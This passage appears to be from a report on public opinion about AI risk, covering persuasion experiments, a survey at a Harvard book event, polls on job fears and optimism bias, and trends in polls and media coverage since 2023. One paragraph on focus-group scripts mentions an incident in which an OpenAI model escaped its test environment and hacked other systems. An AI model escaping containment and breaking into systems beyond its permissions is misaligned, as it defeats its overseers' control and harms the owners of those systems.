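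The loss of confidence in safety testing matters for Witte's theory because a rule that requires companies to test their systems only appeals to people who think tests can find problems. A warning that frightens readers and persuades them that nobody can test AI properly might leave them more alarmed but no more supportive of testing rules. Hou and colleagues did not ask about policy, so this remains untested.

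Stories about particular victims tend to alarm people more than statistics do. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which every story about harm from AI raised concern, but stories about an identifiable person raised it more. Readers found those stories more vivid, which explained the difference. People who warn about extinction cannot easily use such stories, because there are no victims to describe yet.

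A real incident can make warnings about AI more plausible. In July 2026, Engagious played its conservative and liberal groups a script that cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the August groups, the firm replaced the warnings with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. They now found the future dangers plausible.

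Engagious changed other parts of the script between the two rounds. The new version acknowledged that the risks sounded like science fiction, and it replaced an argument that AI makes people stupider with one that AI is dehumanising. With a handful of small groups and no random assignment, the firm cannot separate the effects of these changes from the effect of the incident.

### A book event at Harvard

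Unlike these participants, who read or heard whatever the researchers gave them, the audience at a public event chooses to come. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a talk at Harvard University by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, talked for 35 minutes with the moderator, physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and then took questions from the audience. Kestin and Soares (2026) reported the results themselves in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

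Attendees answered an anonymous survey on their phones before and after. They chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%, for how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. The researchers could match the two surveys for 89 people.

The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but the average, which Kestin and Soares calculated from the middle of each range, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) chose the same range both times, while 33% chose a higher one and 7% a lower one. Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who strongly agreed increased from 73% to 85%.

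The changes depended on how much people said they had already known about the arguments:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One more person had not heard the arguments before. Newcomers changed their estimates the most, and none lowered them. This would be expected if people were learning from the arguments, since those who had already heard them had less to learn. The result for the experts is much weaker. Two of the ten lowered their estimates and the others did not change theirs, which does not show that expertise makes people sceptical.

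Even the pattern for newcomers has another explanation. The survey asked about earlier familiarity only after the event, so someone whose mind the talk had changed might have realised how little they had known before and chosen "a little". Being persuaded would then have made people describe themselves as newcomers.

Self-selection affects both the audience's initial estimates and the increase. People who attended a talk with that title were probably already worried or curious about AI. Before Soares spoke, their median estimate was about 50%. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5%, although that question did not ask them to assume that companies would proceed unimpeded. The audience's estimates are therefore almost no guide to public opinion. The increase is also hard to generalise, because people who thought the idea absurd would mostly have stayed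 at home, and the talk might have persuaded them less or even annoyed them.

The researchers could not match a second survey to 40 of the 129 people who completed the first. If the least impressed listeners left early or ignored the final survey, the average change would look larger than it was. Some of those who stayed may also have felt awkward about giving a low estimate after an hour of arguments for a high one. The statistical tests rule out chance as the cause of the rise, but not these other explanations.

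### Competing messages, repetition and delay

Most of these experiments gave each person one message, with no opposing argument, and measured opinion within the hour. Voters usually hear several sides, many times, over months.

Opposing arguments might cancel out much of a frightening article's effect. Roniger's survey included a limited form of this balance, summarising different opinions about an AI pause before asking whether people supported one. Engagious tested an optimistic script alongside its warnings, but participants did not believe many of the script's claims about health, food and the economy, so the test does not show how a well-made optimistic case would do.

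Balanced information can increase support for AI. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey people, let them learn about and discuss a subject, and survey them again. Stanford CDDRL, a research centre on democracy, describes one on the use of AI in three public services: resettling refugees, helping welfare recipients into work, and deciding on parole. Participants became more supportive of these uses after learning about them. The study included a control group. Parole decisions are very different from extinction, but the poll is a useful contrast with one-sided articles that ask readers to imagine the worst.

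Repeating a message could strengthen it, or people could learn to tune it out. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) gives reason for caution about relying on single sessions. Over eight weeks, an AI assistant worked arguments about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, into people's ordinary conversations, with little effect on their views. A single open conversation about the policy, inside a survey, changed opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. The two treatments differed in openness and focus as well as length, so repetition alone does not explain the gap. Most people come across AI news while thinking about something else, which is more like hearing the assistant's asides than considering an argument in a survey.

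None of the experiments on AI messages described here questioned the same people again weeks later. The closest is a study by Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv, described in King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026). More than 1,500 workers did tasks for a human manager or an algorithmic "AI boss", and weeks later answered questions about using AI in public policy. Working for the AI had little effect on their views, while factual information could shift them significantly. But the study concerned AI in government decisions, and its participants had not read warnings about catastrophe.

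Research on other subjects suggests that much of a message's effect fades, and that the effects of some messages fade faster than others. In Sheen (2025), *Durable attitude change using active processing*, 632 Americans either wrote about legal markets in kidneys or discussed them with a chatbot that argued in favour. The chatbot appealed to the overall good, to moral duty or to emotion, or it told a story. All four approaches changed attitudes at first, and most of the changes lasted a week. After seven weeks, only the story still had a detectable effect. With the four approaches combined, Sheen still found some change after eighteen weeks, but only 350 of the participants remained.

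In a second experiment, Sheen found that people who remembered the conversation vividly changed their attitudes more, but how accurately they remembered the argument made no difference. If AI warnings work the same way, an account of a real break-in could affect opinion for longer than an abstract estimate of risk, even among people who have forgotten the details.

Larger tests of persuasion found that the effects faded faster. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) followed up with people an AI system had persuaded in written conversations and found that about 14% of the effect on their attitudes remained. In a separate study of charitable giving, the effect on new donations was undetectable after about four and a half months.

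If warnings about AI faded as quickly, the 0.21 rise in support for regulation after the negative article in the *Science Communication* experiment would shrink to about 0.03 on a seven-point scale, too small for an ordinary poll to detect. This is only an illustration, because that fading followed a conversation rather than an article. Repeated coverage could also renew the effect before it disappeared, which is one reason a single article is a poor stand-in for months of news.

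## Expecting AI to take other people's jobs

After months of news about layoffs and automation, most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country, but far fewer worry about their own. Quinnipiac University put this contrast in the headline of its April 2025 poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*. A year later, a Quinnipiac professor commented that people seem more willing to predict a tougher job market than to imagine losing out in it themselves. That sounds like optimism bias, people's tendency to think they are safer than others like them. Psychologists disagree about whether the standard evidence for optimism bias shows any bias, and the same doubts apply to the polls on jobs.

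### Weinstein's comparison

In the late 1970s the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 college students how their own chances of experiencing 42 events compared with those of their classmates. The list included good events, such as owning a home or living past 80, and bad ones, such as lung cancer or a heart attack before 40. *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980) reports that the students on the whole rated their chances above average for the good events and below average for the bad ones.

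Researchers who use this comparative method typically ask students to compare their own chance of an event such as heart disease with that of an average student of the same age and sex. Students answer on a scale from −3 (much less likely) to +3 (much more likely). Any one student may be at lower risk than average, but the whole group cannot be, so the answers should average zero if nobody is biased. For bad events the average is usually below zero, which researchers take as optimism.

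Psychologists had published more than 300 articles on the effect by 1998. It also appeared in a Covid-19 study of more than 8,600 people, *Comparative Optimism, Self-Superiority, Egocentric Impact Perception and Health Information Seeking*. Participants were more optimistic about avoiding infection, which they felt they could control, than about how severe the illness would be.

### The statistical objection and the reply

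In a critique of Weinstein's work, Harris and Hahn (2011) showed that people with no bias can produce the same pattern of answers. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017) explain how in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, using the example of lung cancer, which about 6% of people in Britain get.

If everyone knew their own future, the 6% who will get lung cancer would circle +3, the highest answer available. The other 94% would know that their risk is zero, a little below the average of 6%, so they would circle −1. The average answer would be 0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × (−1) = −0.76. A negative average is usually read as optimism, but everyone in this group would have answered correctly. For the average to reach zero, the future patients would have to circle nearly +16, but the scale stops at +3.

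Small samples make the problem worse, because they are more likely to contain too few unlucky people than too many. With five future patients in a hundred instead of six, the average falls to −0.80.

If the objection is right, apparent optimism should depend on how rare an event is, and people should rate their own chances of any rare event as below average, even when the event is good. Kruger and Burrus, in *Egocentrism and Focalism in Unrealistic Optimism (and Pessimism)*, found this pattern among 50 students at the University of Illinois, who rated themselves more likely than average to experience common events and less likely to experience rare ones. Whether an event was good or bad mattered much less. Kruger and Burrus offered a psychological explanation, that people think about their own chances and largely forget that the average person's are similar.

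The study by Harris and colleagues found comparable results, listed event by event in a *Correction* (2017). Participants rated their chances of owning a home above other people's (+1.28) and their chances of living past 90 below other people's (−0.45). Both outcomes are desirable, so wishful thinking should have raised both ratings. Across five studies designed to avoid the statistical problems, Harris and colleagues found no optimism. In two of them, people judged severe outcomes more likely than neutral ones. Harris had already written in *Questioning Optimism* (2015) that the evidence for universal human optimism was questionable.

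Weinstein and three other researchers defended the effect in *Taking Stock of Unrealistic Optimism*. They pointed out that "unrealistic optimism" covers four things, because a person can be too optimistic compared with the facts or with other people, and researchers can look for either error in an individual or in a group's average. They argued that the statistical criticisms mainly affect comparisons between a group's average answer and the average person. A smoker who puts their own risk of lung cancer at 1% is too optimistic whatever scale researchers use.

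The reply is sound, but Weinstein's original finding is still open to the criticism, because it is a group comparison of the kind the critics attacked. Better evidence for some optimism comes from people who gave separate estimates for themselves and for the average person. In Kruger and Burrus's study, students who did this rated bad events as less likely for themselves than for the average person, by 0.32 points on a seven-point scale for common events and 0.77 for rare ones. Polls about jobs also use separate questions.

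### The country, the household and the worker's own job

Pollsters who asked Americans about AI and the national job market in 2026 used different time frames. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center question about the next 20 years, and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) covers the next ten. YouGov (2026) and Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) give no time frame.

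The personal questions vary more. Reuters and Ipsos asked 4,531 adults about jobs in their household (London Mercury, *Reuters/Ipsos poll finds growing anxiety over AI adoption*), and YouGov asked in May about jobs that people and their families depend on. Quinnipiac and Gallup asked employed people about their own jobs. Gallup asked once about worry (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*) and once about likelihood (LatestLY, 2026, *AI adoption in American workplaces increases amid growing concerns over job displacement*).

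| What people said | Source | Who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will reduce the number of US jobs within 10 years | Gallup | Adults | 79% |
| AI will lead to fewer US jobs over 20 years | McClain and Park | Adults | 71% |
| AI will reduce job opportunities | Quinnipiac University | Adults | 70% |
| AI will reduce the number of US jobs | YouGov, February | Adults | 63% |
| Worried that AI could cost someone in the household a job | London Mercury | Adults | 53% |
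| Very or somewhat worried about jobs the family depends on | YouGov, May | Adults | 51% |
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI may make their own job obsolete | Quinnipiac University | Employed adults | 30% |
| Worried that technology could make their own job obsolete | Saad | Workers | 27% |
| Think it likely that technology will eliminate their own job within five years | LatestLY | Workers | 18% |

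The share falls as the question gets closer to the respondent, partly because a household can contain several workers. If two workers each have a 30% chance of worrying about their own job, independently of each other, at least one of them worries in 51% of two-worker households. The household figure of 53% and the own-job figure of 30% may therefore reflect the same amount of worry.

Quinnipiac's poll provides the best comparison because Quinnipiac put both questions to the same sample. Among white-collar workers, 71% expected fewer job opportunities and 32% were concerned about their own job. Among blue-collar workers, the figures were 73% and 22%. Since the gap appeared among people in work, it was not due to retired respondents.

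YouGov also asked the same people about AI's effects on the economy and on themselves in a poll that ended on 1 June. For the economy, 41% expected mostly or entirely negative effects and 17% expected mostly or entirely positive ones. For themselves, 35% expected a negative effect and 37% a positive one. This comparison is looser, since someone could find a chatbot useful at home and still think AI is bad for the economy. YouGov notes that Americans tend to be more positive about their own lives than about other people's on many subjects.

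### Why the gap need not be a bias

Suppose AI will eliminate ten jobs in a company of 100 people. All 100 can correctly predict that the company will have fewer jobs. If they know which jobs are most exposed, 90 can also correctly predict that they will keep theirs. A pollster would then find that 100% expect job losses and 10% expect to lose their own job, a gap of 90 points even though everyone is right. If nobody knows whose jobs will go, each person faces a 10% risk, and all 100 can correctly say that they will probably stay.

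The national questions are about whether the total number of jobs will fall, while the personal questions are about the respondent's own job. Someone who expects a 2% fall and someone who expects a 40% fall would both answer yes to the national question. Employers can also cut jobs by not replacing people who leave, which reduces opportunities without making any current worker redundant.

To find a bias, a pollster would need to ask a representative sample of workers for both the percentage chance that AI will eliminate their own job within five years and the percentage of all workers who will lose their jobs this way. The two averages should match. If workers on average expect 20% of all workers to lose their jobs but put their own risk at 8%, their beliefs are collectively inconsistent.

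Even then, the workers might not be too optimistic about themselves. Harris and colleagues describe a third statistical effect, in which people overestimate how common a rare event is but have reasonable evidence about their own case. Suppose AI will eliminate 10% of jobs, but alarming coverage has led workers to expect 20%. Suppose also that 80% of the workers who will lose their jobs see a warning sign, such as a manager testing software that does their work, and that 20% of the others see one too. The 26% of workers who see a sign would then estimate their own risk at 50%, and the other 74% would estimate theirs at about 6%.

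Their average estimate for themselves is about 17%, which is lower than the 20% they expect for the country but higher than the true 10%. They are too pessimistic about both, though an observer might call them optimistic because their own estimate is the lower one. News that makes people gloomier about the country can therefore widen the gap without anyone thinking wishfully about their own job.

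The most convincing test would compare workers' predictions with what happens to their jobs. Gallup's 18% came from a poll of 3,717 employed adults, according to Carrier Management (2026). If Gallup questioned the same people again in 2031 and found that technology had eliminated the jobs of, say, 40% of those who had thought it unlikely, that would be good evidence of optimism. None of the pollsters cited here asked workers to estimate both risks as percentages, so their polls cannot establish a bias in either direction.

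### Concern among adults under 30

Young adults' views have changed the most. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. Among those aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% to 47%, so the national figure was 52% in both years.

The under-30 group also changed in that time, as people aged 27 to 29 in 2023 left it and teenagers joined, but about three-quarters of the group remained in it. If those people had not changed their minds, the newcomers would have to be about 52 points more concerned than the people they replaced to produce a 13-point rise. Most of the rise must therefore come from people changing their views.

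Young people also became more likely to expect AI to reduce jobs. In Pew's surveys, the share of under-30s who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. In Gallup's, the share of young adults who expected this rose from 62% to 75% in a single year, and the share who expected AI to create jobs fell from 14% to 5%. Young people had been less likely than middle-aged people to expect job losses. They had caught up in Pew's surveys by 2026 but remained behind in Gallup's, because the share of people aged 45 to 59 who expected fewer jobs also rose, from 75% to 84%.

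In Pew's surveys, older people's concern about AI rose mostly between 2021 and 2023, while young people's kept rising. A single wave of alarming news that reached everyone would not easily explain the continued rise among the young. Perhaps young people now see different news, or are finding work harder to get. Brown and Rothschild (2026), in *Concern about finding a job is spiking*, suggest that fear of AI may be lowering Americans' confidence in the job market even if AI is not yet taking jobs. Their survey series began in July 2022 and most recently covered 5,062 adults in autumn 2026. It asks whether people who want work can find it, which is the problem people face when they have just left college.

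### Whether the threat is becoming personal

If people only gradually accept that a danger applies to them, personal worry should catch up with national worry as AI spreads through workplaces. In polls by Quinnipiac University (2026), the share of employed Americans concerned about their own jobs was 24% in May 2023, 21% in April 2025 and 30% in March 2026. On a similar Gallup question, fewer than a quarter of workers were worried in 2023, according to HR Dive, then 20% in 2025 and 27% in 2026. In both polls, worry about one's own job rose clearly only between 2025 and 2026.

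Expectations for the country also rose, however. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting fewer job opportunities went from 56% to 70%, and the gap between that share and the share worried about their own jobs grew from 35 points to 40. The margin of error for employed people was 4.3 points, so little can be concluded from that five-point change. Gallup's gap barely changed, from 53 points to 52, though its two questions came from different surveys. Personal worry grew faster in proportion, by more than two-fifths in Quinnipiac's polls compared with a quarter for national expectations, but the gap in points has not closed.

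The gap was widest among the young. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 81% of Generation Z (adults born from 1997) expected fewer job opportunities, while 26% of those with jobs were concerned about their own. Among baby boomers, the figures were 66% and 35%. The poll probably included about 150 employed Generation Z respondents, so the 26% could easily be off by ten points. When YouGov asked about jobs that respondents and their families depend on, however, under-30s were the most worried age group, with 60% somewhat or very worried.

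The two results are compatible if young people expect AI to affect the careers they hope for more than the jobs they have now. Someone working in a café while applying for office jobs could say that AI won't make the café job obsolete and still fear that it will affect the office jobs. Quinnipiac's question about current jobs would not measure that fear.

### Personal worry, national worry and support for policy

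Politicians would like to know whether people want AI rules because they fear for themselves or for the country. The best available evidence is indirect. Quinnipiac broke down its poll answers by group, so readers can check whether groups that worry more about their own jobs also want more regulation.

| Group | Expect fewer job opportunities | Concerned about own job (employed only) | Say government is not doing enough to regulate AI |
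|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 61% | 26% | 59% |
| Democrats | 78% | 24% | 88% |
| Independents | 73% | 34% | 80% |
| Men | 65% | 23% | 72% |
| Women | 74% | 39% | 75% |
| With a four-year degree | 73% | 30% | 80% |
| Without a four-year degree | 68% | 30% | 71% |

Republicans and Democrats were about equally concerned about their own jobs, but Democrats were 29 points more likely to want more regulation and 17 points more likely to expect fewer opportunities. Graduates and non-graduates were also equally concerned about their own jobs, but graduates wanted more regulation. Women were 16 points more concerned than men about their own jobs, yet hardly differed from them on regulation. In each comparison, demand for regulation followed expectations for the country more closely than worry about one's own job.

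Party loyalty could explain much of this. Democrats may be more likely both to expect harm from big companies and to favour regulating them, without one view causing the other. Within each party, the workers who fear for their jobs might still be the strongest supporters of regulation, which these averages would not show. The result also depends on whether worry about a household member's job counts as personal. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans worried about a job in their household, a gap in the same direction as the one in demand for regulation.

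Personal worry is linked to broader attitudes towards AI. YouGov found that 74% of people who were very worried about their family's jobs were pessimistic about AI's long-term effect on society, compared with 35% of those not worried at all. But being pessimistic about AI is different from supporting a policy, and a general dislike of AI could produce both the worry and the pessimism.

Support for protecting workers also extends well beyond the people who feel threatened. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that eight in ten Americans think the government should make protecting US workers a priority. Even if the eight in ten included everyone who told Reuters/Ipsos that they worried about a job in their household, about 27 points, or a third of that support, would come from people without that worry.

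A politician can therefore win wide approval for protecting workers before many voters fear for their own jobs. That approval may be weak, however. Someone who expects other people to lose their jobs may agree with a law when a pollster asks, but still vote on rent or health care. They may also be less willing to pay for the law, and Labow's question didn't mention its cost. In Downs's cycle, public interest starts to fade when people learn the cost.

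If young people mainly fear never being hired, a law that makes it harder to lay off existing staff would do little for them and might make employers more cautious about hiring beginners. Such a law could be consistent with the national poll numbers and still disappoint the age group whose concern has risen fastest.

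## Publics and governments after the AI alarm of 2023

Americans' expectations about jobs worsened over several years, with no single event to explain the change. Alarm about AI grew much faster in 2023. In the eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose by 14 points, and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a warning about human extinction. Pollsters have since repeated three of their questions, which shows how much of the alarm lasted. Governments also changed what they said about AI, but those changes did not match the changes in public opinion.

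### From ChatGPT to the extinction statement

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later, on 22 March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (2025) places the letter among other alarming news that year, including an article in which the historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote that new AI tools "threaten the survival of human civilisation".

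On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. As Kestin and Soares recount, hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award for their work on AI, also signed.

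The letter asked companies to do something specific and expensive, and none did. The statement was easier to agree with because it named a priority but no policy. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with it in a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours tighter rules on AI. In 2024, Harvard's undergraduate association asked 273 students about the same statement, and about 40% agreed.

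In early April 2023, 69% of American adults told YouGov they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and 13% opposed it. The question mentioned the letter and its signatories' fears, so YouGov tested three versions about a week later. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% with the original wording, and 60% when the question also gave the critics' case, so the arguments made little difference. The 61% was eight points lower than in the first poll, which could mean support was starting to fade. But the drop could also come from the small samples, since only about a third of the 1,000 respondents saw each version, or from a change in the order of the questions.

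### How much coverage grew, and how dark it was

For Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, the question was how coverage differed before and after ChatGPT. They collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 popular English-language news sites in the United States, Britain and India, covering the six months on either side of the release. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842. (Their abstract gives a tenfold rise, but these averages amount to a little over sixfold.)

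They then used software to label the situations described in sentences about AI, such as a warning or a risk. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and the share of labels that were warnings tripled. Two people read 400 of the danger-related sentences and judged AI to be the source of the danger in about a third of those published before the release and about two-thirds of those published after it. Much of this increase came from specific abuses such as fraud, but references to vague or unspecified threats from AI roughly doubled.

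The amount of AI coverage changed far more than its tone. By these figures, the sites published about 50 articles a month with some danger-related language before ChatGPT and about 377 afterwards. If the share of such articles had stayed the same, the number would still have risen to about 317. Readers saw more warnings about AI mainly because they saw more articles about AI. The researchers found their articles through Google, which may favour recent pages, so the true rise may be somewhat smaller. Their data also end on 31 May 2023, the day after the extinction statement, so they miss nearly all coverage of it.

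Other studies have found more positive coverage. Xian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News*, analysed 24,827 articles from January 2018 to November 2023 and found a mostly neutral to positive tone, with articles on regulation and security less favourable. Part of the difference arises because about one in eight of their articles came from PR Newswire and Business Wire, which distribute companies' press releases, and companies seldom describe their products as dangerous.

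Even independent journalists rely heavily on the industry. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a 2018 study of British media in which nearly 60% of articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. In Sweden, *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found a sharp increase in articles from January 2023. Articles about short-term risks increased more than those about long-term risks, and most articles made no argument about risk.

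The tone since 2023 is harder to establish, because researchers have used different outlets and methods. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, a study of 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025, classed 18.3% as positive and 5.1% as negative. Headline counts peaked in October 2024 and January 2025 and declined in mid-2025. By contrast, *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) found that three prominent American dailies were cautious about AI and wrote more about its present uses than about speculative futures. Their coverage was more positive when the only people discussing a tool were its developers or vendors. Both findings may be right, because a headline can be neutral while the article beneath it is cautious.

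*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) found that, in articles from January 2022 to October 2024, right-leaning American outlets emphasised malicious use of AI, while left-leaning outlets emphasised social, economic and environmental harm. Reading the news can therefore make two Americans more worried about AI, but about different risks.

Publishers have a modest commercial reason to prefer bad news. The website Upworthy used to show different visitors different headlines for the same story and record which ones people clicked. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 12,000 of these experiments from 2013 to 2015. In a headline of average length, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes, so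 on the average click rate of 1.39%, one more negative word would add about 3 clicks for every 10,000 people who saw the headline.

Among negative words, sad ones attracted readers, angry ones had no clear effect, and fearful ones put readers off slightly. A headline about the end of humanity might therefore draw fewer clicks than a sad one about a chatbot user who came to harm. Fear may encourage sharing more than clicking, because people share partly to show others what they care about. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* supports the broader point that negativity increases engagement. The Upworthy stories all predate ChatGPT, and readers may respond differently to news about AI.

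### Three questions since 2023

The table shows three questions that American pollsters have asked repeatedly. The first is Pew's, with figures from McClain and Park, and the second is Gallup's. For the third, YouGov asked how concerned people are that AI will wipe out humanity, and the figures combine those who were very or somewhat concerned.

| Answer | 2023 | Lowest since | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
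| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) | 52% (August) | 50% (June 2025) | 52% (June) |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% | 31% (2025) | 39% |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 46% (April) | 36% (December 2024) | 45% (April) |

Only Pew asked its question before the alarm. Its figure was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022. According to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), the December survey began on the 12th, twelve days after ChatGPT's release, when the new chatbot had hardly affected the national mood. By the survey of 31 July to 6 August 2023, the figure was 52%. Pew changed the question's wording after 2021, but this cannot explain the rise, because the question was the same in December 2022 and August 2023.

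Between those two surveys, concern rose by similar amounts at every age: 13 points among adults under 30, 14 among those aged 30 to 49, and 16 in both older groups. This points to a cause that reached nearly the whole country at once, which fits the huge growth in coverage. Personal experience is a weaker explanation. Only 18% of adults had used ChatGPT in 2023, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), so nearly four in five of them would have had to become mainly concerned to produce a 14-point rise on their own. But Pew did not ask the question between December and August, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came before the pause letter, between the letter and the extinction statement, or after both.

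YouGov's series began at the height of the alarm, with a poll of 20,810 adults on 3 April 2023. YouGov (2023) found that 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. Critics objected that earlier questions in the poll had primed people by mentioning "profound risks to society and humanity". YouGov then ran a second poll that asked about extinction before it mentioned the pause, listed AI with eight other possible causes, and let people say that AI could not end humanity. The combined share who were very or somewhat concerned was again 46%.

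Respondents to that second poll were also asked separately how concerned they were about extinction and how likely they thought it was. More Americans were concerned about extinction from nuclear weapons (66%), world war (66%), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%) than from AI. For AI, the share who thought extinction at least somewhat likely (44%) was close to the share who were concerned. For an act of God, 62% thought extinction likely but only 42% were concerned, so people can evidently expect a catastrophe without worrying much about it.

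The figure for AI was 43% in November 2023 (YouGov, 2023) and 36% at the end of 2024, as MarketingProfs reported. It then rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% that June (YouGov, 2025) and 45% in April 2026 (YouGov, 2026), almost exactly the level in the first poll. The polls of December 2024, June 2025 and April 2026 each had about 1,100 respondents and a margin of error of roughly four points, and the first poll and that of November 2023 were larger. Both the fall and the later rise are therefore bigger than chance would easily produce.

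Britain has a longer baseline, because YouGov has asked Britons since 2016 to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. The share choosing robots or AI was 5% in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% in mid-2023, as YouGov (2023) reported just after the extinction statement. AI was the only cause whose share rose between the last two polls. In the year to mid-2023, the share who wanted the government to make contingency plans for threats from AI also rose by 20 points, to 64%. Yet people were no more likely than a year earlier to expect an extinction event in their lifetime, at around one in ten. Support for planning may have grown without a similar rise in that expectation because planning seems to require little.

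### Why one series stayed high and two fell

Pew asks whether people feel more concerned or more excited about AI, while Gallup asks whether AI does more harm than good. Someone can stop answering "more harm than good" by deciding that harm and good are equal, as 52% of Gallup's respondents now say. To leave Pew's "more concerned" group, they would have to become at least as excited as concerned. Few people did. The share more excited than concerned was 10% in 2023 and 9% in 2026. So a person who saw no disaster in 2024 might well have told Gallup that AI was not so harmful and still told Pew that they were more concerned than excited.

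The age figures suggest that this happened mostly among people over 30. Gallup's figure for adults under 30 rose from 30% in 2023 to 36% in 2025, while the national figure fell from 40% to 31%. If under-30s are about a fifth of adults, the share among older adults must have fallen from roughly 42% to 30%, then recovered to 37% in 2026. Over the same two years, Pew's figure for people over 30 fell by only three or four points. This explanation is untested because nobody has asked the same sample both questions, but it would allow both pollsters to be right.

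In Pew's series, opposite shifts among parties and among age groups also cancelled out, leaving the total stable. By June 2025 the Republican figure had fallen nine points from its 2023 level, to 50%, while the Democratic figure had risen to 51%. A stable total over three years is therefore poor evidence that individuals kept the same feelings.

Younger adults were more worried than older ones about AI ending humanity, but less worried about AI in daily life. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about the first, against 30% of those aged 65 and over. In Pew's survey that summer, 42% of under-30s were mainly concerned about AI in daily life, against 61% of those over 65.

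Several events outside the polls could also have caused the fall and recovery. Growing familiarity is the most obvious explanation for the fall, since people often relax about a technology once they use it. In March 2026, YouGov found that regular users expected AI to have positive rather than negative effects on society by 39% to 26%, while 60% of people who had neither used AI nor seen anyone use it expected negative effects. But people who like AI are more likely to take it up, so this gap does not show that use changes minds. Opinion also worsened while use grew between 2025 and 2026, when the share of adults using ChatGPT rose from 34% to 44% and Gallup's harm figure rose by eight points. And in April 2023, 63% of frequent users were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of people who never used AI tools.

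Changes in news coverage do not fit the polls much better. Negative headlines were scarce in late 2024, which matches YouGov's low point. But extinction concern rose between March and June 2025, when the number of AI headlines was falling and nothing comparable to the 2023 statement had appeared. A fuller test would need monthly polls and monthly measures of coverage, and neither YouGov nor Gallup polled often enough.

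Wording cannot explain the changes within YouGov's series, because the question stayed the same, but it strongly affects how much concern a poll records. When YouGov (2025) asked Americans in August 2025 to name up to three likely causes of extinction, 16% included AI, while over 40% said around that time that they were concerned about it. When another YouGov survey asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without mentioning AI, 41% were concerned. Some of the concern about AI that pollsters record may therefore be general unease about technology.

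Job losses could account for the recovery in Gallup's series. The Next Web (2026) reported that Meta and Microsoft cut a combined 23,000 positions on one day in April 2026, citing AI investment. Gallup published its latest figures that July, as Semafor noted, and they also showed more people expecting AI to reduce employment. Job losses cannot explain the recovery in YouGov's series, though. Most of it had happened by June 2025, when YouGov found that 31% of workers expected AI to cut jobs in their own industry, down from 48% in August 2024.

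Data centres are a newer grievance. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37% of respondents would support a new data centre in their area and 28% would oppose one. Support fell to 23% if the centre added $5 to their monthly energy bill, and to 12% if it added $50. Higher electricity bills could well persuade people that AI does more harm than good, but they seem less likely to make anyone fear for the human race. The two series may therefore have fallen and recovered for different reasons, and their similar shape may be partly coincidence.

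### From Bletchley to Paris

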